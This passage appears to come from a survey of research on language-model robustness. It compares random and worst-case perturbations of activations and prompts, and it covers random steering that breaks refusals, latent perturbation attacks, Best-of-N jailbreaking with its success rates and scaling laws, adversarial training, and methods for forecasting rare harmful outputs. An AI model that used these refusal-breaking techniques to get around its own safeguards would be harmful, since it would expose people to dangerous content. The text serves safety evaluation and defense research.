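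*Features that Make a Difference* (Olmo, Wilson and colleagues, 2024) compared how steeply the loss changes along different directions, instead of the effects of larger steps. In most layers of GPT-2, the loss changed faster along differences between real activations than along either kind of random direction. Lee and Heimersheim averaged over much longer steps, so both results can be right. Olmo and colleagues also found that the effect of a perturbation could vary up to a thousandfold with its direction. The perturbation's length predicted its effect poorly. The gradient predicted it better, especially for small perturbations in late layers.

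### How noise could spread too thinly to matter

The usual explanation for plateaus is error correction, in which a model suppresses small signals and keeps large ones. A feature is a property of the text, such as its language or tone, that the model represents as a direction in activation space. Many researchers think models store more features than they have dimensions, which is called superposition. The feature directions then can't all be perpendicular, so each active feature produces small false signals along many others. The model has to suppress these signals to compute reliably, and doing so would also remove random noise, because noise spreads thinly over many features.

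Suppose an activation has 4,096 entries, and a feature switches on only if a perturbation moves the activation far enough along it. A perturbation directly along the feature reaches this threshold at 5% of the activation's length. A random perturbation as long as the activation typically moves it only 1/64 of that length, or about 1.6%, along any one feature, so it switches on about one feature in 1,500. A random perturbation twice as long switches on about one in 18. A threshold like this would therefore make the effect of random perturbations stay flat and then rise steeply as they get longer, as in the experiments.

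A commenter on Heimersheim and Mendel's post argued that similar results should appear even without superposition, as long as the model works properly and represents features as directions. Heimersheim replied that some form of error correction still seemed necessary, but it might not be the form that superposition predicts.

### What an exponent above 2 means

Error correction of this kind should make a model more sensitive to a push along one feature than to an equally long push split between two. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, tested this prediction. They rotated an activation *a* toward a perpendicular direction *u* of length 1, without changing the activation's length:

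$$a(\alpha) = \cos(\alpha)\,a + \sin(\alpha)\,\|a\|\,u .$$

The plateau-breaking angle is the smallest angle α at which activations near the end of the model move by more than a set threshold. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim measured it for pairs of directions and for mixtures of the two directions in each pair. Their main candidates for features were contrastive directions, which they computed by subtracting the average activation for one set of sentences from the average for a matched set. For gender, a matched pair was "He ran home" and "She ran home".

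Let *x* and *y* be the sizes of the push along the two directions when the plateau breaks, each divided by the size that would break it alone. The measurements fit the curve

$$x^p + y^p = 1 .$$

At *p* = 2 the curve is part of a circle, so any mixture of the two directions breaks the plateau at the same overall length as either direction alone. When *p* is above 2, the curve bulges outward and a mixture has to be longer. As *p* grows without limit, the curve approaches a square, where each direction has its own threshold and an even mixture must be 41% longer.

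| Type of direction | Median *p* |
|---|---|
| Contrastive | 2.30 |
| From a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits activations into candidate features | 2.19 |
| From a search for directions with large effects | 2.16 |
| Random, isotropic | 2.02 |
| Random differences between real activations | 2.02 |
| Directions along which activations vary most | 1.97 |

The contrastive result held in six models from different families. Both kinds of random direction gave the same exponent, so this finding depends less on the choice of baseline than the earlier ones do. The exponent also fell steadily from about 2.4 to 2.0 as the researchers rotated contrastive directions toward random ones. In a small artificial network with known features, the exponent was between 3 and 3.4 along the exact feature directions and between 2.3 and 2.6 along slightly inaccurate ones. Nobody knows the true features of language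 models, so the exponents measured in them may be too low.

The case *p* = 2 is mathematically the same as the curved case for weights, where the response is a sum of squares along perpendicular directions. Such a response can't single out more directions than the space has dimensions, so it can't protect the many features that superposition requires. An exponent above 2 removes that limit but doesn't prove that a direction is a feature. In preliminary experiments, searching for the highest exponents found directions that didn't otherwise behave like features. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also acknowledge that models may pull unusual activations back toward usual ones without correcting individual features.

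At *p* = 2.3, an even mixture of two directions needs to be only about 5% longer than a pure one to have the same effect. If the formula held for 4,096 equally sensitive, perpendicular directions, a push spread evenly over all of them would have to be 1.7 times as long as a pure one, or four times as long at *p* = 3. Both figures are far below the factor of 64 for a single harmful direction in a space of this size. The exponent therefore captures only part of the gap between random and worst-case robustness. By design, it excludes how sensitive each direction is on its own, which by one measure differed by a factor of up to 70.

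### Basins, barriers and context

In *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026) moved activations around circles, keeping their length constant, and measured how fast the output of later layers changed. Real activations lay in basins, regions where later layers shrink differences. A barrier usually separated two real activations, and a small step there had a large effect on the output. Pairs of artificial activations mostly shared one basin, even when the researchers matched their averages and correlations to those of real activations. So although matched noise is more realistic than isotropic noise, the model still processes it differently from real activations.

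They found two basins in Llama 3 8B Instruct along the refusal direction, which is the average activation on harmful requests minus the average on harmless ones. In their examples, refusals fell into one basin and compliant replies into the other. Moving the activation at the first token of a reply into the refusal basin made the model refuse to explain why the sky is blue. Later layers could therefore correct a random change that stayed within a basin, while a shorter change aimed into the other basin would alter the reply. The evidence for the two basins comes from a few example prompts, and they tested only the move from compliance to refusal.

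The direction of a change also matters when ordinary rewording makes a model fail. In *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied multiple-choice questions that Qwen3-32B answered correctly before rewording but incorrectly after. They took the difference between one component's outputs on the original and reworded questions and applied it to that component, which repaired 13 of 27 failures. Random changes of the same size repaired none in 108 attempts.

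The useful direction depended on the context. When they rearranged the answer options, 28 of 32 affected rewordings caused a failure in only one of four orders. They recalculated the repairing direction for each order, so the results don't show that one fixed direction would work for all four. They had revised the method after an earlier version gave no clear benefit, though they tested the revised version on new questions. An evaluator who finds the worst direction for one prompt may have to search again for the next.

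### Random directions that break refusals

In activation steering, a developer adds a vector to the activations at every token, usually to change the style or topic of a model's replies. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025), in *The Rogue Scalpel*, steered models in isotropic random directions while asking them to do harmful things. The models never complied without steering, but they complied 1–13% of the time with it, depending on the model and the prompt. These figures come from the revised version of the paper; the first version reported 2–27%.

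Their largest experiment used 1,000 random directions and 100 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B complied in 4.6% of runs when the vector was 0.75 times as long as a typical activation. At that strength, its score on a general knowledge test fell by less than one percentage point, so the model was still working normally. Qwen2.5-7B complied in 3.8% of runs when the vector was half as long as its typical activation. The judge counted nonsense as safe, so garbled text is unlikely to explain these results. Llama's compliance rate varied widely by type of request, from 0.1% for adult content to 13% for fraud.

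Stronger steering wasn't always more harmful. On a single request, compliance reached 18% for Llama-3.1-8B with a vector twice as long as the activation. For Falcon3-7B, it peaked at 3% with a vector 0.75 times as long and then fell, because stronger steering produced nonsense. Steering in the middle and early layers was more harmful than steering in the late ones.

Meaningful directions were not much more dangerous than random ones. Features from a sparse autoencoder also made Llama comply in 4.6% of runs, although they did slightly more damage than random directions in a test on one request. Of 1,000 features, 817 broke at least one refusal, but the most damaging, which represented modal verbs, broke only 35 of 100. A feature can strongly affect a model's output without having much to do with refusals.

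A better predictor is how much a direction overlaps with the refusal direction. In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) steered six models toward traits such as sycophancy and openness while using a simple jailbreak prompt. In five of the models, the cosine similarity between the steering vector and the refusal direction explained at least 85% of the variation in how much steering changed the attack success rate. The rate rose when the vector pointed away from refusal and fell when it pointed toward refusal. The reported statistics imply only about nine vectors per model, so the percentages are uncertain.

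Korznikov and colleagues, however, found that their harmful features were nearly perpendicular to the refusal direction. This may be because refusal depends on several directions. Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, cite evidence for this, and their own results fit it. Steering raised the average attack success rate on Llama-3.1-8B from 1.5% to 12.5%. Removing the standard refusal direction from the steering vectors lowered the rate only to 10.8%, while removing a direction they had trained for the purpose lowered it to 2.3%.

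Their results also show that some conditions can produce results much worse than the average, even without a search for bad directions. The steered Llama model averaged 12.5%, but the worst result among the conditions they tested was 51.2%.

### Taking the maximum over layers

Gu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Robustness of Large Language Models Safety to Latent Perturbations*, compared random perturbations with ones that followed a gradient. For each of 100 harmful requests, they tried nearly every layer, perturbing one at a time and repeating the perturbation at every generated token. In the table, the any-layer attack success rate is the share of requests for which the perturbation worked in at least one layer, and the peak-layer rate is the success rate in the most vulnerable layer.

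| Model | Random, any layer | Gradient, any layer | Random, peak layer | Gradient, peak layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 96% | 99% | 41% | 82% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 89% | 100% | 45% | 74% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, base | 99% | 99% | 69% | 64% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, base | 96% | 100% | 55% | 73% |

Random noise looks almost as harmful as a gradient when measured by the any-layer rate, which takes the most damaging of about 32 attempts at each request to Llama-3.1-8B, one per layer. If a random perturbation worked 10% of the time in each layer, independently, it would work in at least one of 32 layers 97% of the time. Gu and colleagues found that successes tended to occur in several layers for the same request, so the average success rate per layer is probably somewhat higher than 10%.

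The any-layer rate is therefore a worst case over layers, even though the direction within each layer is random. Both methods score close to 100% on it, so the gradient has almost no room to do better. The peak-layer rate leaves more room because it averages over requests before taking the maximum over layers. By that measure, the gradient doubled the success rate on the Llama model trained to refuse.

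The choice of layer probably explains part of the difference between Gu and colleagues' 41% and the 4.6% that Korznikov and colleagues found on the same model. Korznikov and colleagues fixed the layer in advance and averaged over 1,000 directions. Gu and colleagues reported the worst layer, mostly with one random seed, so a few unusually damaging draws could raise their figure. They also used longer perturbations and different requests.

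Even the gradient results don't show the worst case. In the peak layer of the base version of Llama, the gradient perturbation did less damage than random noise, which can't happen if the search finds the most damaging direction. Gu and colleagues took a single step as long as the activation itself, but the gradient is reliable only for much smaller steps. A perturbation that long could also cancel the activation completely, so a thorough search at that size would probably break any model.

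### How plateaus and broken refusals fit together

Random perturbations can leave most outputs unchanged and still break some refusals, partly because of their size. Adding a random vector rotates an activation by about 37 degrees if the vector is 0.75 times as long as the activation, 45 degrees if it is equally long, and 63 degrees if it is twice as long. The experiments on refusals therefore used perturbations near or beyond the edge of the 40-degree plateau found in GPT-2, though the edge may be elsewhere in other models and layers.

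The plateau experiments also mostly changed the activation of one token, while the refusal experiments changed the activations of many consecutive tokens. Gu and colleagues found that the effect accumulated, with more attacks succeeding as replies got longer. The two kinds of experiment also measured different outcomes. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim took the median response over 30 inputs, and a median can stay flat while 4.6% of runs end in compliance.

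The number of dimensions also matters, because a random vector spreads its length across all of them. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, a random vector 0.75 times as long as the activation typically moves it by only 1.2% of its length along any one direction. If a single direction controlled refusal and the boundary were flat, a failure rate of 4.6% would put the boundary about 2% of the activation's length away, so an aimed push could be nearly 40 times shorter than the random one. With billions of dimensions, as in the weights, noise of the same total length would almost never cross a boundary at that distance.

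Korznikov and colleagues' data suggest that there is more than one such direction. They averaged 20 random vectors that had each made a model comply with the same request. If one shared direction were responsible, averaging would cancel most of the vectors' other components and increase the share of the vector's length along that direction by a factor of about 4.5. That should be enough to break nearly every refusal. On other requests, the averaged vector raised compliance from 5.7% to 63.4% for Falcon3-7B and roughly doubled it, to 50.4%, for Llama-3.1-70B, but lowered it for Qwen2.5-32B. The successful vectors must have something in common, but the harmful directions seem to differ from one request to another.

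Even with ten harmful directions among 4,096, a random perturbation has only about 5% of the worst possible effect. An evaluator who sees random noise break a few percent of refusals should therefore expect much shorter perturbations in a chosen direction to break the same refusals.

### Training against worst-case activations

Latent adversarial training tries to make a model safe under the most damaging changes to its activations. Let *f* be the layers before the perturbation, *g* the layers after it, *y* the desired reply to a prompt *x*, and *L* the loss. The developer minimizes

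$$\sum_{x}\;\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} L\big(g(f(x)+\delta),\,y\big).$$

For each example, a gradient search finds a harmful δ, and the training step then adjusts the weights so that the model gives the desired reply despite δ. In *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024) hoped this training would also prevent failures on unusual inputs that developers hadn't thought to test. They were not trying to stop attackers who can edit activations.

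The experiments included training on random changes of the same length as the worst-case ones, a control that many similar studies lack. On photographs, all of the best compromises between ordinary accuracy and robustness came from training on worst-case changes to the activations. These tests used types of attack absent from the training, along with hidden triggers that the researchers had planted. The advantage was smaller for a classifier that detects descriptions of injuries in text. Worst-case changes to the activations gave the best balanced compromises, but random changes, or worst-case changes to the input layer, sometimes gave better results at less balanced ones. In some experiments on language models, adversarial training made a planted trigger more effective.

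In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) searched for changes to activations that produce a specific harmful reply, rather than any change that makes the desired reply less likely. They tested Llama-3-8B with an attack that writes the beginning of the model's reply. The attack succeeded 48.8% of the time on the original model and 13.5% after ordinary refusal training. Adding worst-case changes to the input layer and four later layers during training reduced this to 6.8%. An automated search for harmful prompts succeeded 19.7%, 3.9% and 0.9% of the time on the same three models. The score on a general knowledge test fell from 63.8% to 61.3%.

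These are large improvements, but the main comparison has no version trained on random changes of equal length, so it is unclear how much of the benefit came from choosing the worst direction and how much from disturbing the activations at all. Developers still use the method. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) applies it to three models to prevent leaks of private information, searching for harmful changes in four layers at once.

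Gu and colleagues instead trained models on random perturbations, in layers where such perturbations had already stopped the models from refusing. On a test set of similar cases, the peak-layer success rate fell from 36% to 13% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, but only from 35% to 30% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The training and test perturbations were both random, so the improvement is evidence of better average-case robustness, although Gu and colleagues call the method adversarial. Testing the trained models with gradient perturbations would show whether worst-case robustness also improved.

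## Inputs: ordinary variation, repeated tries and optimized prompts

Weights and activations are numbers, so an evaluator can change them by as little as they like, whereas the smallest change to a prompt is one character. Most users can change only the prompt, but they can keep changing it, so for inputs the number of tries often matters more than the size of each change.

### What replaces distance in text

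The simplest substitute for distance is edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one text into another. It is easy to compute but a poor measure of how much the meaning changes. Adding "not" is a small edit that can reverse an instruction, while random capitals can change half the letters in a request and leave its meaning intact.

Paraphrases keep the meaning but change the wording, so they are usually far apart in edit distance. Cao, Cai and colleagues collected ten paraphrases of each test prompt for *On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models* (2024). Turning one version into another took, on average, about 72 word edits per 100 words. A set of paraphrases has no natural radius, so an average over it depends heavily on who or what wrote them.

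A third option is to change the embeddings, the lists of numbers that the model's first layer looks up for each token. Length and dimension then have their usual meaning, and an evaluator can add Gaussian noise. But a noisy embedding almost never matches a real token, so the result describes how the network behaves near a prompt, not how it responds to text a user could type. Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, used embedding noise for most experiments and adjusted its strength for each model until roughly 1–5% of tries produced a harmful reply. Because of this adjustment, the experiments can compare how success grows with more tries, but not how much noise each model withstands.

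### Average and worst phrasing

Cao and colleagues asked seven models to do everyday tasks and had a judge compare each answer with one from GPT-4 Turbo. A score of 50% means the two are equally good. For each task, they took the worst, average and best scores over the original prompt and its ten paraphrases, then averaged each over all tasks. The table gives the results for four of the models.

| Model | Original wording | Worst of 11 | Average of 11 | Best of 11 |
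|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 17.5% | 5.4% | 20.0% | 39.9% |
| Llama-2-13b-chat | 27.5% | 4.8% | 24.0% | 52.1% |
| Gemma-1.1-7b-it | 29.6% | 8.7% | 31.0% | 62.4% |
| Llama-2-70b-chat | 32.2% | 9.4% | 29.2% | 54.9% |

Llama-2-13b has a higher average score than ChatGPT but a lower worst score, so the average and the worst case can rank models differently. The models tested are old, and the test measures answer quality rather than safety.

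Wording may not explain the whole gap. The lowest of eleven varying scores typically falls about 1.6 standard deviations below their average, whatever makes them vary. If a model's answers or the judge's verdicts change from one run to the next, the worst score partly reflects chance. Scoring several answers to each version would separate the effect of wording from this random variation.

The worst phrasing also differs from model to model. The three Llama models had the same worst prompt in only 2% of tasks, and the two Gemma models in 13%. If the models' worst prompts were unrelated, they would match by chance in about 0.8% and 9% of tasks, respectively. Cao and colleagues' measure of agreement implies that the seven models' full rankings of the eleven versions have an average pairwise correlation of only about 0.1. Neither the likelihood a model assigned to a prompt nor the model's internal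 activations predicted which version would do worst. An evaluator who finds a bad phrasing for one model therefore has to search again for the next.

Newer results on harmful requests show much larger effects. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* used another model, Grok-3, to reword 309 harmful requests in 25 ways each, none intended to get around refusals, and estimated the chance that each version would draw a harmful reply. For one request to Llama-3.1-8B, the estimated chance rose from about 1 in 8 million with the original wording to 28% with the most harmful rewording. Picking the highest of 25 estimates favors overestimates, but plain sampling confirmed that the rewordings with the highest estimates produced harmful replies sooner.

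Ten thousand tests of the original wording would almost certainly have found no failure. The average failure rate over all 26 versions would have been at least 1%, even if the other 25 never failed, because one bad phrasing can raise the average that much.

### From one try to many

Language models usually pick each word partly at random, so the same prompt can draw a refusal on one try and a harmful reply on the next. If each try fails with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one failure in *N* tries is

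$$1-(1-p)^N .$$

If *p* is 1 in 10,000, a single try is almost always safe, but 10,000 tries produce at least one failure 63% of the time. Someone can find a failure this way without gradients or any knowledge of the model, as long as the service lets them keep trying.

Two sets of requests can have the same average failure rate but differ on this figure. In each row below, a single try fails 1 time in 10,000 on average.

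| How the chance of failure is spread | Requests that fail within 100 tries | Within 10,000 | Within 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| All requests fail at 1 in 10,000 | 1.0% | 63% | 100% |
| Half never fail, half fail at 1 in 5,000 | 1.0% | 43% | 50% |
| 99% never fail, 1% fail at 1 in 100 | 0.6% | 1% | 1% |

For an average failure rate *A*, the share of requests that fail at least once in *N* tries lies between *A* and 1 − (1 − *A*)<sup>*N*</sup>. The share is highest when all requests have the same chance of failing, because extra tries add less for a request that has probably failed already. It is lowest when every request either always fails or never does, because repetition then changes nothing. If *A* is 1 in 10,000 and *N* is 10,000, the limits are 0.01% and 63%.

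Real models can be closer to the upper limit than the lower one. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, the researchers also put 313 harmful requests to five open models without any jailbreak. For each request, they first took the single reply made of the most likely words, then 10,000 random replies.

| Model | Requests with a harmful single reply | With at least one harmful reply in 10,000 |
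|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B look equally safe in the first column. With a small number of random replies per request, Llama failed on fewer requests than Qwen, and it failed on more only after about 1,000 replies per request.

The judge's errors accumulate over repeated tries, just as the model's failures do. If an automated judge wrongly flags one safe reply in 10,000, a perfectly safe model has a 63% chance of being marked as failing at least once in 10,000 tries. A judge accurate enough for a single-reply benchmark may therefore be useless for tests with repeated tries, unless people check the replies it flags.

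Repetition is surprisingly effective, given that in high dimensions the best of a billion random perturbations does less than twice the damage of the best of a thousand. It works because a yes-or-no failure needs only enough damage to cross a boundary. Suppose random variation moves a model's tendency to comply along a bell curve, and the model complies beyond some threshold. If the threshold is 3 standard deviations away, one try succeeds 0.13% of the time, and 10,000 tries almost always include a success. At 4 standard deviations, 10,000 tries include a success 27% of the time, and at 6, about 0.001% of the time. Repeated tries therefore come close to the worst case only for requests that the model narrowly refuses.

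### Random variation of the prompt

Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, varied the prompt as well as the reply. They made random surface changes, such as changes in capitalization, to 159 harmful requests from HarmBench. They tried each request until they got a harmful reply or reached 10,000 attempts. An automated judge flagged harmful replies, and people reviewed them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then a leading commercial model, complied with 0.6% of the unaltered requests on a single try. It complied with 41% within 100 varied tries and 78% within 10,000. Within 10,000 tries, GPT-4o complied with 89% and Gemini 1.5 Pro with 50%.

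Varying the prompt worked much better than repeating it. On three commercial models, 500 varied tries succeeded on 3.5 to 22 times as many requests as 500 repetitions of the original prompt. With randomness in the replies turned off, repetition barely helped.

When Hughes and colleagues resubmitted successful variants, they drew harmful replies only about 20% of the time. They conclude that the method works by adding variety to the inputs, rather than through any property of particular changes. The search had found prompts that made failure more likely but did not guarantee it.

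They also noticed a regular pattern in the growth of the attack success rate, ASR:

$$-\log(\text{ASR}) \approx a\,N^{-b},$$

where *a* and *b* are constants fitted to each model. This is a power law, in which every tenfold increase in tries multiplies the left-hand side by the same factor. Curves fitted to the first 1,000 tries on text predicted the success rate at 10,000 with an average error of 4.4 percentage points. They tended to be too low for the models that the attack broke most often.

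### Why a power law might appear

For any single request, a model's chance of surviving *N* tries falls exponentially, as (1 − *p*)<sup>*N*</sup>, where *p* is its chance of failing on each try. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) explains how the average over a set of requests can still follow a power law. After *N* tries, the model has failed on nearly all requests with *p* well above 1/*N* and almost none with *p* well below it, so the share it has survived is close to the share with *p* below about 1/*N*. If that share shrinks by a constant factor each time 1/*N* drops tenfold, the average follows a power law. The power law comes from the mix of easy and very hard requests. Not all models have the right mix, and Llama 3 8B, for example, did not follow a power law.

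Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, turned this explanation into a forecasting method. They assume that the chances of failure follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for numbers between 0 and 1. One of its two parameters, α, describes how common very small chances are. If *U*(*n*) is the share of requests still unbroken after *n* tries, then for large numbers of tries

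$$U(N) \approx U(n)\left(\frac{n}{N}\right)^{\alpha}.$$

For example, suppose 100 tries break 80% of requests and α is 0.3. Ten times as many tries halve the unbroken share, from 20% to 10%, so 1,000 tries should break 90%.

Across twelve combinations of attack, model and judge, forecasts for 1,000 tries based on 100 tries had an average error of 1.7 percentage points and a largest error of about 6. A simpler method, which treats each request's observed failure rate as its true rate, had an average error of 12 points. It assumes that a request with no failures in 100 tries will never fail, so it misses requests that would fail with more tries.

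Their results confirm that single-try rates don't determine the rest of the curve. Against GPT-4.1-mini, prompts from a model trained to write attacks succeeded more often on the first try than random surface changes did, but by 15 tries the random changes had the higher success rate. Feng and colleagues also warn that the fitted parameters may change with the set of requests.

### The dispute over the power law

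Biroli argues that the power law is an illusion and that the logarithm of a request's chance of failure roughly follows a bell curve across requests. A bell curve has fewer extreme values than a power law requires, so requests that are extremely hard to break would be rarer than Feng and colleagues assume, and the unbroken share would fall faster and faster. For one version of Qwen2.5, the measured exponent rose from 0.1 at two tries to above 2 between 100 and 1,000 tries. Doubling the number of tries leaves 93% of the unbroken requests intact at an exponent of 0.1, but only 25% at an exponent of 2.

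In forecasts from 100 tries to 10,000, the bell curve was more accurate than the Beta distribution on both models tested. Its estimates of the share of requests still unbroken were off by a factor of about 1.2, compared with 1.7 and 2 for the Beta distribution. But for the smaller model, the two forecasts separated only once that share was below 0.1%, less than one of the 400 requests. By then, both curves imply that someone with a few hundred tries can break nearly every request.

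The choice of judge mattered more than the choice of curve. The main experiments used a judge that flagged 4.4% of replies as unsafe, while a stricter one flagged 0.3% of the same replies. In a blind audit on one model, people agreed with 14% of the first judge's flags and 79% of the stricter judge's. With stricter labels, up to 43 of the 400 requests never failed, and the bell curve still gave the better forecasts. The evidence against a fixed exponent therefore doesn't depend on the lenient judge, although the success rates do.

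*Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models* (Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan, 2026) reports a different departure from the power law. Adding adversarial text to the prompt changed the growth of attack success from slow and polynomial to exponential. Biroli suggests that such a change can come from testing a limited number of requests. Once the model has been jailbroken on all the others, only the hardest request remains, and the chance that the model keeps resisting a single request always falls exponentially with repeated tries. In Biroli's data, the change came later with larger sets of requests, as this explanation predicts.

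That doesn't rule out a real effect of the added text. If an attack raises every request's chance of failure to at least 1%, the share of requests still unbroken after *N* tries is at most 0.99<sup>*N*</sup>, however many requests the test includes. To separate the two explanations, researchers could repeat the attack with much larger sets of requests and check whether the exponential phase begins at the same number of tries.

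*Systematic Scaling Analysis of Jailbreak Attacks in Large Language Models* proposes another curve, a saturating exponential, which relates attack success to the attacker's computing resources. Such a curve can level off below 100%, as in the example where half the requests never fail. Ten thousand tries are too few to distinguish a request that never fails from one that fails once in a billion, so a good fit within the tested range is weak evidence about the level the curve eventually reaches.

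### When tries are not really different

All these curves assume that each try is a new draw. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) report in *Depth, Not Breadth* that their own experiment broke this assumption. One attack produced the same prompt every time, and they had set the model to always pick the most likely words, so the attack's hundred recorded tries were effectively one try repeated, although every stored reply was genuine. They turned on random sampling and reran everything.

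They now recommend counting the distinct replies to each request and dividing by the number of tries. After the repair, the ratio was between 0.97 and 1 in their main experiments. A low ratio is a useful warning, but a high one doesn't prove that the tries are independent. A hundred differently worded refusals would score 1 even if the same feature of the prompt caused them all.

The same experiments show why the share of tries that a defense stops is a poor measure of its strength. With Gemma-2-9B, the experiments included 100 tries at each of 100 harmful requests. When the model judged each request itself before answering, it stopped 99.8% of tries, but the about 20 that got through were spread over 12 requests. A separate classifier stopped only 95.6% of tries, but the about 440 that got through were concentrated in 10 requests. Zhang and colleagues attribute the wider spread under the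 self-check to the check being random too, so each try gets a new safety decision.

### Forecasting failures too rare to observe

A failure rate can be too low for any practical test to detect and still matter in a popular service. OpenAI said in its *DevDay 2026 Recap* (September 2026) that it had 1.2 billion weekly users. If each sent one prompt a week and the model failed on 1 prompt in 100 million, there would be 12 failures a week. To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is no higher than 1 in 100 million, an evaluator would have to run about 300 million representative prompts without seeing a failure.

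Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, avoid this by measuring a probability for each prompt instead of waiting for failures. They estimate the chance that a prompt produces a particular harmful behavior, even if it is tiny, and study how the highest of these chances grows as the number of prompts increases. Let *Q*(*n*) be the level that one prompt in *n* exceeds, which makes it a quantile. Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums, suggests that for many distributions

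$$-\log\big(-\log Q(n)\big) \approx c + k\log n .$$

They fit this straight line to the ten highest chances in the test set and extend it.

Suppose the most dangerous prompt in 100 has a 0.1% chance of producing the behavior, and the most dangerous in 1,000 has a 1% chance. The logarithm of the chance shrinks in magnitude by a third between the two, and on the fitted line it shrinks by the same proportion with every further tenfold increase in the number of prompts. The forecast is then 4.6% for the most dangerous prompt in 10,000 and 13% for the most dangerous in 100,000.

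Their main test covered requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts to make forecasts for 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores instead of using only the highest ones, gave forecasts that were too low 72% of the time. Typical prompts, which dominate an average, were a misleading guide to the most dangerous ones.

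The errors were still large, averaging a factor of about 50 on a logarithmic scale. For most of these tests, Jones and colleagues measured the chance of one specific sentence, which is quick to compute but misses other harmful replies. In a smaller test that counted any reply containing a key piece of information, they correctly predicted in three cases out of four whether the most dangerous prompt's chance of producing such a reply would exceed 50%.

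The method assumes that the test prompts come from the same distribution as users' prompts, and that the ten highest chances lie far enough into the tail for the straight-line relationship to hold. Going from 1,000 test prompts to 1.2 billion means extrapolating over about six orders of magnitude. Jones and colleagues expect the method to extend to such scales, but they tested it over at most three orders of magnitude. They also exclude attackers who adapt their prompts to the model.

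*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* reports accurate forecasts of worst-case risk on unseen prompts, using better estimates of the risk from each prompt. However, the researchers split the reworded requests at random, so versions of the same request could be in both the test set and the supposedly unseen set. The split therefore tests forecasting across rewordings well, but only weakly tests forecasting to new kinds of request.

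### Low-probability estimation

Forecasting extrapolates from measured probabilities to larger numbers of prompts. Low-probability estimation tries to calculate how often prompts from a stated distribution produce a given output, even if no test prompt has produced it. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested methods for doing this on tiny models with one to four layers. The rare event was a particular token being the model's most likely next token. They chose events with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion, established the true values with 4.3 billion random inputs, and allowed each method only 65,536 runs of the model.

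One approach is importance sampling, a reweighting method that *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* applies to a model's replies and that here is applied to its inputs. An input that is 1,000 times as likely under the new distribution as under the original gets a weight of 1/1,000. The estimate is right on average if the evaluator can compute these ratios and the new distribution can produce every input that causes the event. In practice, the search also has to find some of those inputs.

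The other approach, activation extrapolation, can estimate the probability of a rare token without finding any input that produces it. The evaluator records the model's final activations on ordinary inputs and splits each one into two parts, one along a direction that favors the rare token and one containing everything else. Combining every first part with every second part turns 65,536 recorded activations into 4.3 billion artificial ones, and the estimate is the share of these that produce the token. This assumes that the two parts are independent, but the method guarantees only that they are uncorrelated, so extreme values of the two can still tend to occur together.

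Wu and Hilton found that importance sampling was more accurate than activation extrapolation, and that both beat plain sampling. They remain interested in activation extrapolation because some failures may be too hard to find by search. Their example is a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a function whose output looks random. Because of that randomness, it is easy to estimate how often a chosen output occurs, even though nobody can find an input that produces it.

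Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, repeated the tests and found that importance sampling often returned exactly zero for the rarest events because it had found no input that caused them. Activation extrapolation gave estimates that were too high, especially for those same events. Wu and Hilton had adjusted each method's estimates before scoring them, using a formula fitted to the true probabilities. That adjustment hid the zeros, and nobody could make it for a real model whose failure rate is unknown.

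Parulekar and Liu propose splitting the rare event into a series of less rare ones. If one activation in ten passes a first threshold toward the rare token, one in ten of those passes a second, and so on, then one in a million passes six thresholds. At each stage, the method discards the activations that fall short and makes altered copies of the rest. Its estimates were centered closer to the truth, but they varied more from token to token. The method relies on a fitted distribution to describe extreme activations, and when that distribution was wrong, some estimates were far too low.

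The best method depends on how heavily each kind of error is penalized. Parulekar and Liu's method usually did best when overestimates and underestimates were penalized equally. Activation extrapolation did better when underestimates were penalized much more heavily, because it tends to overestimate. An evaluator deciding whether a model is safe to release may prefer that bias, since relying on an estimate of zero could mean missing a real danger. So far, the evidence covers only single tokens in very small models, and nobody has shown that these methods work for long harmful replies from a large model.

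### Optimized prompts

Random tries don't use the results of earlier ones. An optimized search uses those results, or the model's gradient, to choose the next try, much as a thief might use the clicks of a combination lock. A lock with ten dials has 10 billion combinations, so guessing at random is impractical, but if each dial clicks at the right digit, 100 turns are enough. Random guesses succeed equally often whether or not the dials click, so their success rate doesn't show which kind of lock it is.

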